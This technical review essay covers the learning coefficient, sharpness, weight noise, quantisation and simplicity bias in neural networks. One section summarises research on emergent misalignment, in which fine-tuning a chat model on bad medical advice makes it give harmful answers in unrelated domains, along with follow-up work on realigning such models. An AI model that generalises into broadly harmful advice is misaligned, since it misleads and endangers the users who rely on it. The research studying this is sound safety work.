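In *The generalization phase diagram*, Vaintrob looks at which abilities a network loses as the tolerance loosens. He describes a program, very approximately, as a collection of components called circuits. Each circuit has a complexity, the amount of code it needs, and an importance, the share of cases it handles. A simple program for conjugating French verbs might have one circuit for regular verbs and a separate one for each irregular verb. A programmer short of memory would keep the circuit for regular verbs and drop the others.

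The sampler that estimates λ also has a tolerance, which is set by t. It weights settings by e^(−tE), where E is the excess loss, so a smaller t allows more excess loss. Suppose a component works in a fraction 2^(−b) of the nearby settings, so specifying it takes b bits, and losing it raises the loss by Δ. The settings in which it works then have a combined weight of about 2^(−b), compared with about e^(−tΔ) for the rest, so the component usually survives when t is above 0.69b/Δ.

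For example, a general rule might take 20 bits and reduce the loss by 0.5, while a memorised exception takes 10 bits and reduces it by 0.001. As t falls, the exception disappears at about 6,900 and the rule at about 28. The rule needs a region a thousand times smaller than the exception does, but it is less fragile because it reduces the loss much more, so it survives a far looser tolerance.

However, the order depends on what causes the change. Random noise of a fixed size perturbs weights regardless of how useful their component is, so it will break the rule before the exception if the rule needs more precise weights. Vaintrob's order therefore applies to noise only where the general components also tolerate less precise weights than the exceptions do.

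He describes a spectrum of components, with no sharp division between memorising and generalising. His toy task classifies ten-letter strings by whether they begin with one of a set of listed prefixes. With an alphabet of 100 symbols, the list contains one prefix of length one, 100 of length two, 10,000 of length three, and so on. The prefixes of each length match 1% of all strings. A program that always answers no is wrong 10% of the time. Learning the one-letter prefix reduces the error by one percentage point, and reducing it by another point requires learning all 100 two-letter prefixes. Each further point requires 100 times as many prefixes as the last.

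Test error cannot distinguish these levels, because prefixes of every length are as common in test data as in training data. A finite training set also limits how far the spectrum extends. With a million examples, memorising one example improves training accuracy by one millionth, the same as learning a three-letter prefix. Learning longer prefixes is a less efficient way to improve accuracy than memorising examples, so Vaintrob's account predicts that a network under pressure to be efficient would not learn those prefixes.

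The prefix task is a thought experiment. Nina Panickssery and Vaintrob tested part of this account on trained networks in *investigating the learning coefficient of modular addition*, a hackathon project. Modular addition means adding two numbers and taking the remainder after division by a prime p. A network can learn a general method, whose complexity in theory grows in proportion to p, or memorise the table of answers, which has on the order of p² entries. For comparison, they also trained networks on tables of random answers, which a network can only memorise.

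The estimated λ grew almost linearly with p in the networks that generalised, and roughly quadratically in those that memorised. For tables of size 5 to 25, the estimate for memorising networks nearly matched the number of memorised entries, apart from a constant offset. The quadratic fit worsened for larger tables, where the networks had too few weights to memorise well. The linear estimates differed from the theoretical value by a factor of about two.

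Networks trained on the largest prime had between four and seven copies of the general method, yet their estimates were all within about 10% of each other. Damage to one copy leaves the others working. This result counts against simple measures of curvature, such as a count of Hessian eigenvalues, which would either grow with the number of copies or miss the redundancy.

This is good evidence that the estimate separates rules from memorised items on one very regular task. It is only indirect evidence about which fails first, because Panickssery and Vaintrob compared separately trained networks. They also tracked the estimate during training and reported that it reflected the shift from memorising to generalising. A reader could not find the shift in their graph and suggested that falling training loss might explain the rise in the estimate.

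Vaintrob cautions that the division into separate circuits breaks down even in very simple cases. He says a large language model would probably have millions of overlapping behaviours, with no visible step between regular and irregular verbs.

### One function at any sharpness

The comparisons above assume that the scale of the weights is meaningful, but rescaling the weights around a ReLU unit changes the curvature without changing the function. Dinh, Pascanu and colleagues (2017), in *Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets*, showed how large this change in curvature can be. A network with two weights and output w₂ × max(0, w₁x) illustrates their argument. Its only training example has input 1 and correct output 1. For positive w₁ the loss is ½(w₁w₂ − 1)², so every pair of positive weights whose product is 1 is a solution. All of these solutions compute the same function, max(0, x).

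At each minimum, one eigenvalue of the Hessian is zero and the other is w₁² + w₂². The curvature is therefore 2 at weights (1, 1), about 100 at (10, 0.1), and about a million at (1000, 0.001).

Dinh and colleagues prove this for whole layers. Multiplying one layer by α and dividing the next by α can make the largest eigenvalue and the trace arbitrarily large. In deeper networks, rescaling can raise nearly all of the nonzero eigenvalues above any chosen value. The number of exceptions is at most the number of weights in the smallest layer.

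A measure based on the worst loss within a fixed distance fails in the same way. A circle of radius 0.1 around (10, 0.1) contains the point (10, 0), where the network always outputs zero. Dinh and colleagues could not construct a similar failure for a version that searches only a random subspace, at least with the ordinary weights.

Volume fails for a different reason. The solutions of the two-weight network form a curve that extends to infinity in both directions, and the low-loss region around it has infinite area. Dinh and colleagues prove that the low-loss region around every non-trivial solution of a ReLU network with one hidden layer has infinite volume, so by this measure all of these solutions are equally flat. Restricting the weights to a bounded box makes the volume finite, but the result then depends on the box. If the output may be wrong by at most 0.1, the area is 0.92 when neither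 weight may exceed 10, and 2.76 when neither may exceed 1,000.

This counterexample was aimed at the claim that flat solutions generalise better, and it doesn't refute the formula for random noise. Noise with σ = 0.1 raises the expected loss by about 0.01 at (1, 1) and by about 0.5 at (10, 0.1), where the noise is as large as the second weight, so the rescaled network really is more fragile. Both points lie in the same connected low-loss region, so they share a single volume even though their fragility differs fiftyfold. How much a given amount of noise matters therefore depends on where the network is in the region, not only on the region's volume.

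Rescaling can increase sharpness without limit, but it can't reduce it below a positive minimum. In the two-weight example, where sharpness is w₁² + w₂², that minimum is 2. *Deep linear networks for regression are implicitly regularized towards flat minima* (2024) derives such lower limits for deep linear networks, where the smallest possible sharpness grows in proportion to depth. For a chain of L weights whose product must be 1, the minimum is L. Unlike the sharpness at a single point, this minimum is the same for every weight setting that computes the function.

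### Scale-adjusted sharpness and the learning coefficient

One reply to Dinh and colleagues is to measure changes relative to the size of the weights. If we multiply each weight's second derivative by the square of the weight and add up the results, the two-weight network scores 2w₁²w₂², which equals 2 at every solution. This score measures sensitivity to noise proportional to each weight. Noise of 10% raises the expected loss by about 0.01 at (1, 1), at (10, 0.1) and at every other point on the curve.

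*A Reparameterization-Invariant Flatness Measure for Deep Neural Networks* (2019) proposes a measure designed to be unaffected by such changes. Wen and colleagues credit Kwon and colleagues (2021) with a scale-adjusted version of sharpness-aware minimisation, a training method that seeks flat solutions. Another correction, spherical sharpness, rescales the whole weight vector to length 1 before taking the largest eigenvalue. It suits networks whose output stays the same when all the weights are scaled up by the same factor, but it doesn't correct for increasing one of w₁ and w₂ while decreasing the other.

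The right adjustment for weight brittleness depends on how the weights are disturbed. Computers usually store weights in floating-point form, where the rounding error is proportional to the size of the number, so a scale-adjusted measure is appropriate. On a fixed grid, the error is the same for large and small weights, so the ordinary trace is appropriate. *Sharpness Minimization Algorithms Do Not Only Minimize Sharpness To Achieve Better Generalization* (Wen, Li and Ma, 2023) gives cases where even the flattest solutions of a two-layer ReLU network don't generalise, so no adjustment of this kind settles whether flatness predicts test error.

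Dinh and colleagues also object more broadly that flatness means nothing until one has specified the coordinates. A researcher could describe the same family of functions in different coordinates by replacing the weights with any smooth, invertible function of them, and this can turn a sharp solution into a flat one or the reverse. This is a serious problem for generalisation, because the choice of coordinates does not affect predictions, but less so for weight brittleness, because rounding and noise act on the weights that the computer stores.

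The objection does not apply to the learning coefficient, because Lau and colleagues proved that such changes leave it the same. Near a solution, the change multiplies small volumes by a factor that stays between two positive constants. As ε shrinks, the new volume V(ε) therefore stays between two constant multiples of the old one, so the learning coefficient, which is the exponent in the volume law, does not change, and neither does its multiplicity.

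Unlike λ, the volume at a fixed tolerance depends on the choice of coordinates. Doubling every coordinate in a thousand dimensions multiplies it by 2^1000, or about 10³⁰¹. Dinh and colleagues' rescaling multiplies the volume of a small patch around a solution by α raised to the difference between the two layers' weight counts. Two researchers using different coordinates can agree on λ but disagree about which of two solutions has the larger volume around it.

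Because λ stays the same under every change of coordinates, it can't measure how steep the loss is in the actual weights, and the damage from a given amount of noise depends on that steepness. At both (1, 1) and (10, 0.1), the loss is quadratic across the curve of solutions and constant along it, so λ is ½ at each point. But the same noise does fifty times as much damage at (10, 0.1).

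## Experiments on weight noise, compression and further training

Researchers can calculate both the volume of the low-loss region and the damage from noise for a network with two weights, but neither calculation is practical for a trained language model. Instead, they usually disturb the weights by adding random noise, switching off units, rounding the weights or training the network on new data, and record how much the loss rises. The results often agree with the idea that solutions needing more precision break sooner. However, longer training, larger weights and higher curvature tend to occur together, and any of them could make a network fragile without changing its effective dimension.

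### A narrow rule and a general one

Developers pretrain a language model to predict a very large body of text, then fine-tune it on a smaller dataset. Fine-tuning on harmful examples from one domain, such as bad medical advice, often makes the model give harmful answers on unrelated subjects too, which researchers call emergent misalignment. A model that gave bad advice only about medicine would fit the same examples, so it isn't obvious why training produces the broader behaviour. Soligo, Turner and colleagues (2026) obtained both the narrow and the broad solution and compared them in *Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard*.

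They worked with a 48-layer chat model with 14 billion weights. They froze those weights and trained three versions of a small addition to layer 24. The smallest was a steering vector, a list of 5,120 numbers that the model adds to the layer's activity whatever the input. The other two were low-rank adapters of ranks 1 and 32, which are pairs of thin matrices whose product modifies a weight matrix.

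Ordinary fine-tuning on 6,000 examples of bad medical advice gave the general solution. The model then gave bad advice on about 60% of medical questions and misaligned answers to about 40% of general ones. Mixing in good advice from other domains did not give the narrow solution. The model was still generally misaligned when only one-sixth of the data was bad. Diluting the bad advice 1:12 removed the general misalignment, but the model then gave bad medical advice less than 5% of the time. Penalising the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the fine-tuned and original models on examples from other domains did give the narrow solution. This divergence measures how far the fine-tuned model's predicted probabilities depart from the original model's. With a strong penalty, the model gave bad medical advice up to 65% of the time and no misaligned answers to the general questions.

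Soligo and colleagues call a solution efficient if it reaches a low loss with a small norm, which is the square root of the sum of the squared weights. They multiplied each trained addition by a range of factors and recorded the loss on the medical training data at each norm. The general solution reached a lower loss even when each was scaled to its best norm, and its best norm was usually smaller. To test stability, they replaced the trained weights x with √(1 − a²)x + ay, where y is random noise perpendicular to x and a sets the noise level. The narrow solution's loss rose faster with noise in all three versions.

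So the solution with an extra condition did break sooner. This shows relative stability but doesn't measure volume directly, since two solutions with equal volumes can differ fiftyfold in their tolerance of noise. The size of the weights might also explain part of the difference. If y is as long as x, as the formula suggests, the noise moves the weights by roughly a times their norm. A narrow solution with 1.5 times the norm would move 1.5 times as far, and its loss would rise 2.25 times as much even if the curvature were the same.

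The two solutions also aren't minima of the same loss. When Soligo and colleagues removed the penalty and continued training, the narrow solution turned into the general one, so a downhill path must have led away from it. This is a kind of fragility under further training, but it comes from the slope of the loss, whereas V(ε) measures the low-loss volume around a minimum.

One possible explanation is that the narrow solution must recognise a medical question before it misbehaves, and any uncertainty about the domain raises its loss. The loss for each word is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave it. A probability of 90% gives a loss of 0.11, while a probability of 1% gives 4.6, so a few failures to recognise the domain can outweigh many good predictions. The condition may also need extra weights with precise values, which would raise the effective dimension, but measuring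 loss, norm and noise tolerance can't confirm this. In a presentation of the work, Soligo and colleagues caution that their measures lack strong theoretical grounding and that they haven't validated them for predicting how models generalise.

Stability against noise also does not guarantee stability against new data. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) describes experiments in which a few well-behaved examples seemed to erase emergent misalignment almost at once. Much of this effect came from a difference in response length. When lengths were matched and the meaning was preserved, the models could repeatedly become misaligned and realigned. The general solution may therefore tolerate random noise well but still be easy to train away, and small details of the training data can change how permanent it looks.

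### Switching off units in networks that memorise

An older line of work removes parts of a network. *On the importance of single directions for generalization* (2018), by Morcos and colleagues, starts from the idea that a network that memorises random labels must use more of its capacity than one that finds structure in the data. The memorising network should therefore depend on more "single directions", meaning the activity of one unit or one fixed combination of units. The experiments tested this by ablation, holding a unit's activity at a constant value. Holding it at zero has the same effect as setting all the unit's outgoing weights to zero, so this amounts to a large and very structured change to the weights.

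Morcos and colleagues found that networks that had memorised their labels were more sensitive to random noise. They also trained 200 networks with the same architecture on CIFAR-10 and ablated growing numbers of units in several random orders. The five networks that generalised best kept their accuracy longer than the five that generalised worst. The second comparison is more useful for the argument from volume because all the networks were solutions to the same problem.

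Effective dimension would predict this order, but ablation also tests redundancy. It could therefore distinguish networks that λ does not, such as the modular addition networks with different numbers of copies of the same method. Weight norm could also explain the order: if a memorising network has larger weights, removing one unit takes away a larger contribution to the output. The comparison would be more convincing between networks with matched norms and redundancy.

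Later work suggests that many different solutions can memorise the same labels. *Memorization in image classification* (2026) reports that networks that perfectly memorised the same random labels still differed substantially on unseen inputs, depending on their initial weights. An ablation curve for one such network therefore describes only the region around one solution, not the total volume that all of them fill.

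Removing components from transformers, the type of network behind most language models, gives less regular results. Urdshals and colleagues deleted random attention heads, which carry information between positions in a text, then retrained the remaining weights for 1,000 steps. The loss varied so irregularly with the number of heads deleted that they did not plot the results against λ.

### The learning coefficient and tolerance of rounding

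Urdshals and colleagues got much clearer results for rounding the weights, or quantisation. They tested Pythia language models with between 14 million and 6.9 billion weights, using public checkpoints (copies of the weights saved during training) from step 2,000 to step 90,000. They rounded each checkpoint's weights to an evenly spaced grid, chose the grid's range to minimise the damage, and found the fewest grid levels that kept the rise in loss within 0.5.

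Checkpoints with a higher estimated λ needed more levels. Over selected ranges of checkpoints, a linear fit explained at least 98% of the variation. This is direct evidence that the estimate tracks tolerance of rounding in fairly large networks, and the closest any of these experiments comes to testing effective dimension itself.

The experiment supports the trend but not the formula's actual numbers. The formula gives about (λ/d) log₂(1/ε) bits per weight. At a tolerance of ε = 0.5, this is λ/d bits, which is at most half a bit because λ can't exceed d/2. Even the coarsest usable grid in the experiment, which has only zero, one positive value and one negative value, needs more than one bit per weight.

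The trend has other possible explanations. In most of the models λ rose smoothly with training time, and plotting the required number of levels against the training step gave similarly shaped curves. Along a single training run, almost any quantity that grows steadily would fit well. Weight size is one such quantity, and the noise experiments suggest that it matters. When Urdshals and colleagues added noise in proportion to each weight, models with higher λ mostly tolerated less of it, as expected. The relationship was more complicated when the noise was the same size for every weight, probably because the weights changed in size during training.

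Replacing weight matrices with lower-rank approximations gave a similar but looser relationship. Models with higher λ generally had to keep more of their weights, although the amount needed levelled off late in training for the largest model.

The estimator also undercounts directions with curvature far below γ/(nβ). Urdshals and colleagues set nβ to 30 and γ to 300, so this threshold is 10. A direction with curvature h far below 10 adds only about h/20 to the estimate, so together these directions add about one-twentieth of their share of the Hessian's trace. The damage from rounding also grows with the trace. The estimate and the required number of levels could therefore rise together mainly because both increase with curvature, rather than because of the number of degenerate directions.

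Urdshals and colleagues acknowledge that the estimates are sensitive to these settings and probably differ from the true λ. Comparing models with the same trace but different numbers of curved directions would better test whether effective dimension adds anything beyond the trace.

### Why long-trained models lose more when rounded

If training on more data makes a model store more detail, more of its weights should need precise values. Consistent with this, *Scaling Laws for Precision* (2024) reports that rounding the weights of a finished language model increased its loss more when the model had seen more tokens (words or pieces of words) per weight. The pattern held for simple rounding to the nearest level and for two more sophisticated methods, GPTQ and AWQ. It also held in a 30-million-weight model when the researchers changed how the learning rate fell during training.

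The learning rate controls the size of each training step, and developers normally reduce it before training ends. Catalan-Tatjer, Ajroldi and Geiping (2025), in *Training Dynamics Impact Post-Training Quantization Robustness*, argue that this reduction explains most of the pattern. They studied checkpoints from six families of open language models, with up to 32 billion weights and 15 trillion training tokens. In the clearest example, the 3-billion-weight model SmolLM3, rounding error rose early in training, stayed roughly level for trillions of tokens while the learning rate was constant, then rose sharply when the learning rate fell.

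Public checkpoints can't fully separate the causes, so Catalan-Tatjer and colleagues trained their own models. They trained a model with 160 million weights on up to 100 billion tokens at a constant learning rate, and made copies in which they reduced the rate after 12, 28, 46, 64 or 82 billion tokens. All the copies ended with similar rounding errors. The team also repeated the earlier comparison with two schedules. Rounding error grew with the amount of data under a cosine schedule, which lowers the learning rate gradually throughout training. Under a constant rate followed by a short decay, it grew more slowly in a model with 70 million weights and did not grow in the one with 160 million.

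The check on a model with 30 million weights in *Scaling Laws for Precision* doesn't fully answer this objection. It replaced the cosine learning-rate schedule with a linear decline, but if the decline lasts for the whole run, a longer run still spends more steps at low learning rates.

Curvature gives a plausible mechanism. If the loss along one direction has curvature h, a gradient step with learning rate η multiplies the distance from the minimum by 1 − ηh. When h is above 2/η, each step overshoots by more than the last, and training can't settle there. Lowering the learning rate from 0.001 to 0.0001 raises this limit from 2,000 to 20,000, so training can settle in more sharply curved regions. The optimisers used for language models adjust their steps in more complicated ways than plain gradient descent, but Catalan-Tatjer and colleagues found the same pattern when training them. The trace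 of the Hessian was stable at a constant learning rate and rose abruptly during the decay, closely following the rounding error.

They also compared runs with different peak learning rates. In the runs with lower rates, rounding moved the weights a shorter distance but raised the loss more. A steeper loss landscape around those weights can explain the larger increase despite the smaller rounding errors. Among runs that reached a similar loss before rounding, rounding raised the loss less in the run with a learning rate of 0.003 than in the one with 0.001.

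These results are strong evidence against the idea that more training data necessarily makes a model need more precision. They don't exclude a role for effective dimension, because the loss before rounding also falls during the decay, and the model could be learning finer details then. But the trace would rise just as much if the same number of curved directions became steeper, so effective dimension isn't needed to explain the rise.

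Other interventions suggest that the fragility is avoidable. Catalan-Tatjer and colleagues averaged the weights of several checkpoints from a run with a constant learning rate. At full precision the average did slightly worse than the models whose learning rate had decayed, but after rounding to 3 bits it did better than all of them. Stronger weight decay also reduced the rounding error at a similar loss, though the learning rate had a larger effect. More training didn't always increase the damage from rounding. In SmolLM3, the damage fell when the developers trained the model to handle longer texts, rose during a later stage that taught reasoning, and fell again over the next two stages.

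#### Outliers and large weights

A few unusually large weights could also make rounding more harmful. Suppose a grid has 16 levels and all the weights lie between −1 and 1. The spacing is about 0.13. If one weight grows to 10 and the grid stretches symmetrically to include it, the spacing becomes 1.33, and the average squared error for the other weights rises a hundredfold. The loss landscape need not have changed at all. (Many practical methods limit this problem by using a separate grid for each small group of weights.)

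*When Flat Minima Fail* (2026) tests the outlier explanation in a model whose performance at 4 bits collapsed after its ordinary loss had stopped improving. It measures outliers by excess kurtosis, which is high when a distribution has many extreme values. Kurtosis fell during the collapse, and its correlation with the rounding gap was −0.26 over 16 checkpoints from the whole run. The paper treats this as a refutation of the outlier explanation, which is a little strong because the correlation is weak and kurtosis could miss a handful of extreme weights in one matrix. Still, if outliers had been driving the collapse, one would expect them to increase during it.

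Outliers can also appear in a network's activations, the numbers that pass between its layers. *S2D* (2026) attributes these to growth in the spectral norm of the weight matrices, the largest factor by which a matrix can stretch its input. *S2D* shrinks only the largest of these factors and reports better performance after quantisation. When developers round activations as well as weights, the norm of the weights is therefore a good alternative to effective dimension for explaining how well a network performs afterwards.

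Low-dimensional structure can coincide with greater fragility. *Disentangling Geometry, Performance, and Training in Language Models* (2026) uses effective rank, which measures how many directions a weight matrix mainly uses. Some models with 4 million weights had extremely low effective rank and performed well at full precision, but deteriorated severely after rounding. Models with 28 million weights mostly showed the same tendency, while the results at 75 million were less consistent. Effective rank isn't the same as the learning coefficient λ, but a lower rank generally means a lower λ in linear networks, so this result is a reason not to assume that lower-dimensional solutions are sturdier. The fragile small models had also been trained with little weight decay, which makes it easier for weights to grow large.

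### Fine-tuning after long pretraining

Fine-tuning also disturbs a model's weights. In *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*, Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025) asked whether longer pretraining makes a model lose more of its existing abilities during fine-tuning. They fine-tuned checkpoints of OLMo-1B, an open language model with about a billion weights, to follow instructions. For each checkpoint, they chose the learning rate that worked best on the new task.

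The model improved throughout pretraining, but its fine-tuned versions eventually got worse with more pretraining. After fine-tuning, the version pretrained on 3 trillion tokens scored up to 3% lower than the version pretrained on 2.3 trillion on AlpacaEval, a test of following instructions, and 2% lower on ARC, a set of science questions. Springer and colleagues call this catastrophic overtraining. They didn't find it in OLMo-7B, which has about seven times as many weights, with up to 3 trillion tokens of pretraining.

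The checkpoints came from a single run, so the later ones also had lower learning rates. To remove this difference, Springer and colleagues trained small models from scratch, with 15 to 90 million weights and 4 to 128 billion tokens, and reduced the learning rate to zero in every run. They then added the same amount of random noise to each model. The damage increased steadily with the number of pretraining tokens. The noisy models' performance improved with more pretraining at first, then declined once the extra damage exceeded the improvement from pretraining.

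Fine-tuning with a fixed learning rate had a similar effect. The researchers also tuned the learning rate for each of six tasks, using the 30-million-weight model. Longer pretraining eventually worsened performance on the new task itself for two of the six. For four, it worsened the fine-tuned model's predictions of ordinary web text, the original pretraining task. A smaller learning rate could sometimes protect the old abilities, but the model then learned the new task less well.

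#### What the linear theory explains

Springer and colleagues explain this with a network of two square matrices, trained to reproduce a third. Such a network learns the target's singular values one at a time, from largest to smallest, and each can be thought of as a new feature. Learning a feature of strength s lowers the loss by s² but adds about 2kσ²s to the expected damage from noise, where k is the width of the matrices and σ² is the variance of the noise. Learning the feature therefore lowers the expected loss under noise only if s is greater than about 2kσ².

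For example, with a width of 100 and σ = 0.05, the threshold is 0.5. A feature of strength 2 lowers the loss by 4 and adds 1 to the damage, while one of strength 0.2 lowers the loss by only 0.04 but adds 0.1 to the damage. With longer pretraining, the network learns more of these weak features, so the original network can improve while the noisy one gets worse.

The damage in the formula depends on the total strength of the features, so one feature of strength 4 adds as much as four of strength 1. In this model, that total equals the sum of the squared weights in each matrix. Although this looks like an effective-dimension explanation, since each feature adds directions in which noise can do harm, the size of the weights accounts exactly for the increase in damage, whatever the number of features.

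The theory for fine-tuning relies more on the number of features the network has learned. Fine-tuning can move a learned feature towards the value that suits the new task, but a feature the network hasn't learned stays at zero. Longer pretraining teaches the network more features, so it can lose more during fine-tuning. How much it loses depends on how the two tasks differ, which can't be determined from the volume around the original solution.

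#### The learning-rate reply

Rofin, Varre and Flammarion (2026), in *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining*, attribute the effect to lowering the learning rate during pretraining. They estimated the sharpness of five language models by adding random noise to the weights and measuring how much the predictions changed. In SmolLM3 and Apertus 8B, which were trained for long periods at a constant learning rate, this sensitivity stayed flat during those periods and rose steeply when the rate fell. SmolLM3 also began to forget much more during fine-tuning at that point.

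The learning rate used for fine-tuning had a similar effect in experiments on four models with about a billion weights each. Among runs that reached the same loss on the new data, those with higher learning rates lost more of their general abilities, and their internal activity moved further from the original model's.

Suppose a step of size η changes the internal activity in proportion to η and lowers the new loss by gη − ½hη², where g is the slope and h the curvature. The change in activity per unit of improvement is then proportional to 1/(g − ½hη). For a fixed slope, this ratio depends only on the product hη, so a larger step and a higher curvature increase it in the same way. Rofin and colleagues observed this equivalence in OLMo-1B, where starting from a later and sharper checkpoint had the same effect as raising the fine-tuning learning rate.

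The reply doesn't account for Springer and colleagues' controlled experiments, where every run ended with a learning rate of zero and sensitivity still increased with the number of tokens. However, those runs used cosine schedules, and Catalan-Tatjer and colleagues found that much of the apparent effect of data on rounding error disappeared when they replaced a cosine schedule. Repeating the noise and fine-tuning experiments with a constant learning rate followed by a decay of fixed length would show how much of the increase comes from the data.

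Rofin and colleagues call their evidence convincing but say it can't technically establish causality. They cite concurrent work by Watts and colleagues, who reduced forgetting by controlling sharpness during pretraining. Such an intervention is better evidence that curvature itself matters, but it can't separate the effect of steepness from the effect of volume, because lowering the curvature also enlarges the low-loss region.

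## Why simple functions occupy more of parameter space

A low-loss region surrounds one solution, but many separate weight settings can compute the same function. To compare a simple function with a complicated one, we have to add up all the settings that compute each. Under a prior, this total is the probability that a randomly drawn network computes the function, called the function's prior mass. It depends only on the prior and the parameter–function map, not on the task or training method.

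### Counting the weights that matter

Suppose that a computer stores each weight as a few bits and that a random draw makes every combination of bits equally likely. If a network computes a function exactly when k particular bits have the required values, a random draw produces that function with probability 2^-k. This probability doesn't depend on the total number of weights, so a function that fixes 100 bits has the same prior probability in a network of a thousand weights as in a network of a billion, as long as all the other bits are free.

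A spare hidden unit with random weights adds something to the output, but if its outgoing weight is zero, its incoming weights can take any value without changing the function. Take a network with 100 inputs, one hidden layer of 1,000 units, a single output and 4-bit weights, one of whose 16 values is zero. It has 101,000 weights, or 404,000 bits. It can compute any function that a network with only five hidden units can compute, if five of its units copy the small network and the other 995 have outgoing weights of zero. The copy fixes 505 weights and the zeros fix 995, for a total of 1,500 weights or 6,000 bits. The remaining 99,500 weights can take any value. The function's prior mass is therefore at least 2^-6,000, compared with 2^-404,000 for a single exact setting of all the weights.

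### Where the freedom comes from

If a unit's outgoing weight is zero, its incoming weights can take any value without changing the network's output. A ReLU unit also has no effect on the output if its incoming sum is negative for every input in the data. Its outgoing weight can then take any value, and its incoming weights can move as long as the sum stays negative. No weight needs an exact value in this case, so the number of bits needed to specify an inactive unit doesn't grow when the computer stores the weights at higher precision.

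Weights can also change without changing the network's output when units are redundant. Two units with the same incoming weights always have the same activity, so only the sum of their outgoing weights matters, and we can raise one and lower the other by the same amount. If their outgoing weights are equal and opposite, the units cancel, and their shared incoming weights can change together without affecting the output. More generally, the activities of several units may be linearly dependent. For example, if the activity of unit 3 always equals the sum of the activities of units 1 and 2, we can add any amount to the outgoing weights of both units 1 and 2 and subtract the same amount from that of unit 3.

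These arrangements contribute very different amounts of volume. In the network with 100 inputs, silencing two units by setting their outgoing weights to zero fixes two weights. Making them cancel fixes 101, since all 100 incoming weights must match and the two outgoing weights must be negatives of each other. With 4-bit weights, the cancelling arrangement is about 2^396 times rarer.

When a function leaves part of the network unused, some parameters can vary without changing the function, and this freedom favours simple functions. Rescaling the weights around an active ReLU unit also preserves the function, but it does not favour simple functions because it is possible whatever function the network computes.

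### Counting functions in random networks

So far "simple" has meant "computable by a small network", which makes the argument nearly circular. Valle Pérez, Camargo and Louis (2018), in *Deep Learning Generalizes Because the Parameter-Function Map Is Biased Towards Simple Functions*, tested the claim with a separate measure of simplicity. Their network had seven binary inputs, two hidden layers of 40 ReLU units each, and one binary output. Seven binary inputs have 128 possible combinations, which allow 2^128, or about 3 × 10^38, possible functions. They checked that the network could express almost all of these functions, then drew its weights at random up to 10^10 times and counted how often each function appeared.

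The functions' frequencies varied over as many orders of magnitude as could be detected with that sample. If every function were equally likely, even 10^10 draws would almost certainly never produce the same one twice. The r-th most common function had a probability of about 1/(89r), so the most common one appeared in roughly 1% of draws. This formula has no adjustable constants. If it holds for all 2^128 functions, their probabilities span about 39 orders of magnitude, although the sample is large enough to confirm only the top of that range. Changing the distribution of the weights made very little difference.

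To compare frequency with complexity, Valle Pérez and colleagues used 10^8 draws. They wrote each function's 128 outputs as a string, in a fixed order, and calculated its Lempel–Ziv complexity, which is low when a compression program can build the string from repeated patterns. All the high-probability functions had low complexity. The results fitted an upper bound of the form

P(f) ≤ 2^(−aK + b)

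where P(f) is the function's probability, K is its complexity, and a and b depend on the network but not on the function.

The argument for the bound is similar to the one about message length. The Kolmogorov complexity K of a function is the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. One way to write such a program is to describe the network's architecture and then identify the function among those it can compute. A function with prior mass P takes about −log₂ P bits to identify. The shortest program can't be longer than this description, so P can be at most about 2^-K times a constant that depends on the architecture.

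This rules out a large prior mass for a complicated function but doesn't guarantee one for a simple function. The same bound holds for models that generalise badly. Valle Pérez and colleagues acknowledge that the theory predicts the form of any bias a map has, but doesn't prove that the map is biased. The evidence for a strong bias is therefore the count itself, which was only possible because the network was so small. To test a larger network, they drew weights for a four-layer convolutional network 250 times and recorded how it labelled 1,000 CIFAR-10 images. More probable labellings were again simpler, this time by a measure based on how often a small change to an image changes its label. This is weaker evidence, because they had to estimate the probabilities with an approximation that treats the network as infinitely wide.

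### Weakening the bias

If the bias towards simple functions causes good generalisation, a network with less of it should generalise worse. In *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor*, Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2025) varied the bias in a ten-layer tanh network on the same seven-input task by drawing the weights from normal distributions with standard deviations from 1 to 8. With large weights, a deep tanh network enters a chaotic regime, in which a slight difference between two inputs grows from layer to layer until the outputs are unrelated. Similar inputs then often get different answers, and the bias weakens.

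Mingard and colleagues trained networks on 64 of the 128 inputs until they made no errors, then tested them on the other 64. On simple targets, networks initialised with a weight standard deviation of 8 did much worse than those initialised with 1. On very complex targets, both did poorly. A learner that picks uniformly among the 2^64 functions that fit the training data did no better than chance on any target.

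Mingard and colleagues estimate that even the chaotic network gave the simplest functions about 10^25 times the average probability. But the average is 2^-128, or about 3 × 10^-39, so each of these functions still had a probability of only about 3 × 10^-14. The number of functions with complexity K grows roughly as 2^K, so the complex ones together had most of the prior mass. In the network with a standard deviation of 1, the probability of each function fell about as fast as the number of functions rose as complexity increased, so a random draw was about equally likely to produce any level of complexity. A bias slightly too weak to offset the growth in the number of functions can therefore leave simple functions with almost none of the volume.

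In another test, Mingard and colleagues discarded every function above a chosen complexity. Raising this limit steadily increased the uniform learner's error, since it had more wrong functions to choose from. The strongly biased network's error hardly changed once the limit was high enough to include the target function, because the network was so unlikely to learn the more complex functions.

This is stronger evidence than a correlation within one network, because the architecture stayed the same while the prior changed. However, larger initial weights also change training, so the comparison doesn't fully isolate the effect of the prior. It also doesn't establish how closely gradient descent follows the prior in larger networks.

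### Architectures without the bias

The size of the weights hardly affects the simplicity bias of ReLU networks. Doubling all the weights and scaling the bias terms to match multiplies a ReLU network's output by a positive number, so a classifier that uses only the output's sign makes the same decisions. A tanh network lacks this property. *Neural Redshift* (Teney, Hartmann and colleagues, 2024) compared many designs to find which favour simple functions.

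*Neural Redshift: Random Networks are not Random Functions* measures the complexity of the functions that networks compute when their weights are drawn at random. Each network has two inputs, so evaluating it on a grid of points gives a greyscale picture of its function. Three measures of the picture's complexity agreed closely: the average frequency of the waves needed to reproduce it, the average order of the polynomials needed, and Lempel–Ziv compression. Virtually all random ReLU networks computed simple functions, whatever their depth or weight size. With tanh, Gaussian or sine units, complexity rose sharply with depth and weight size.

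Residual connections, which add a layer's input to its output, kept complexity low for every type of unit. Layer normalisation, which rescales the activity in each layer, removed the effect of weight size. Multiplying one internal signal by another increased complexity, even with ReLU units. Width had no effect, which agrees with the counting argument's prediction that spare units need not make complicated functions more likely.

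Teney and colleagues also built a network with no preference among frequencies, by fixing its incoming weights so that each hidden unit produced a sine wave of a different frequency. With random outgoing weights, the network computed functions that looked like white noise. It could be trained by gradient descent but was practically useless. A simplicity bias therefore depends on the network's design, and having many weights is not enough to produce one. ReLU networks can still compute complicated functions, but these need "precisely-adjusted weights", which random sampling is very unlikely to find.

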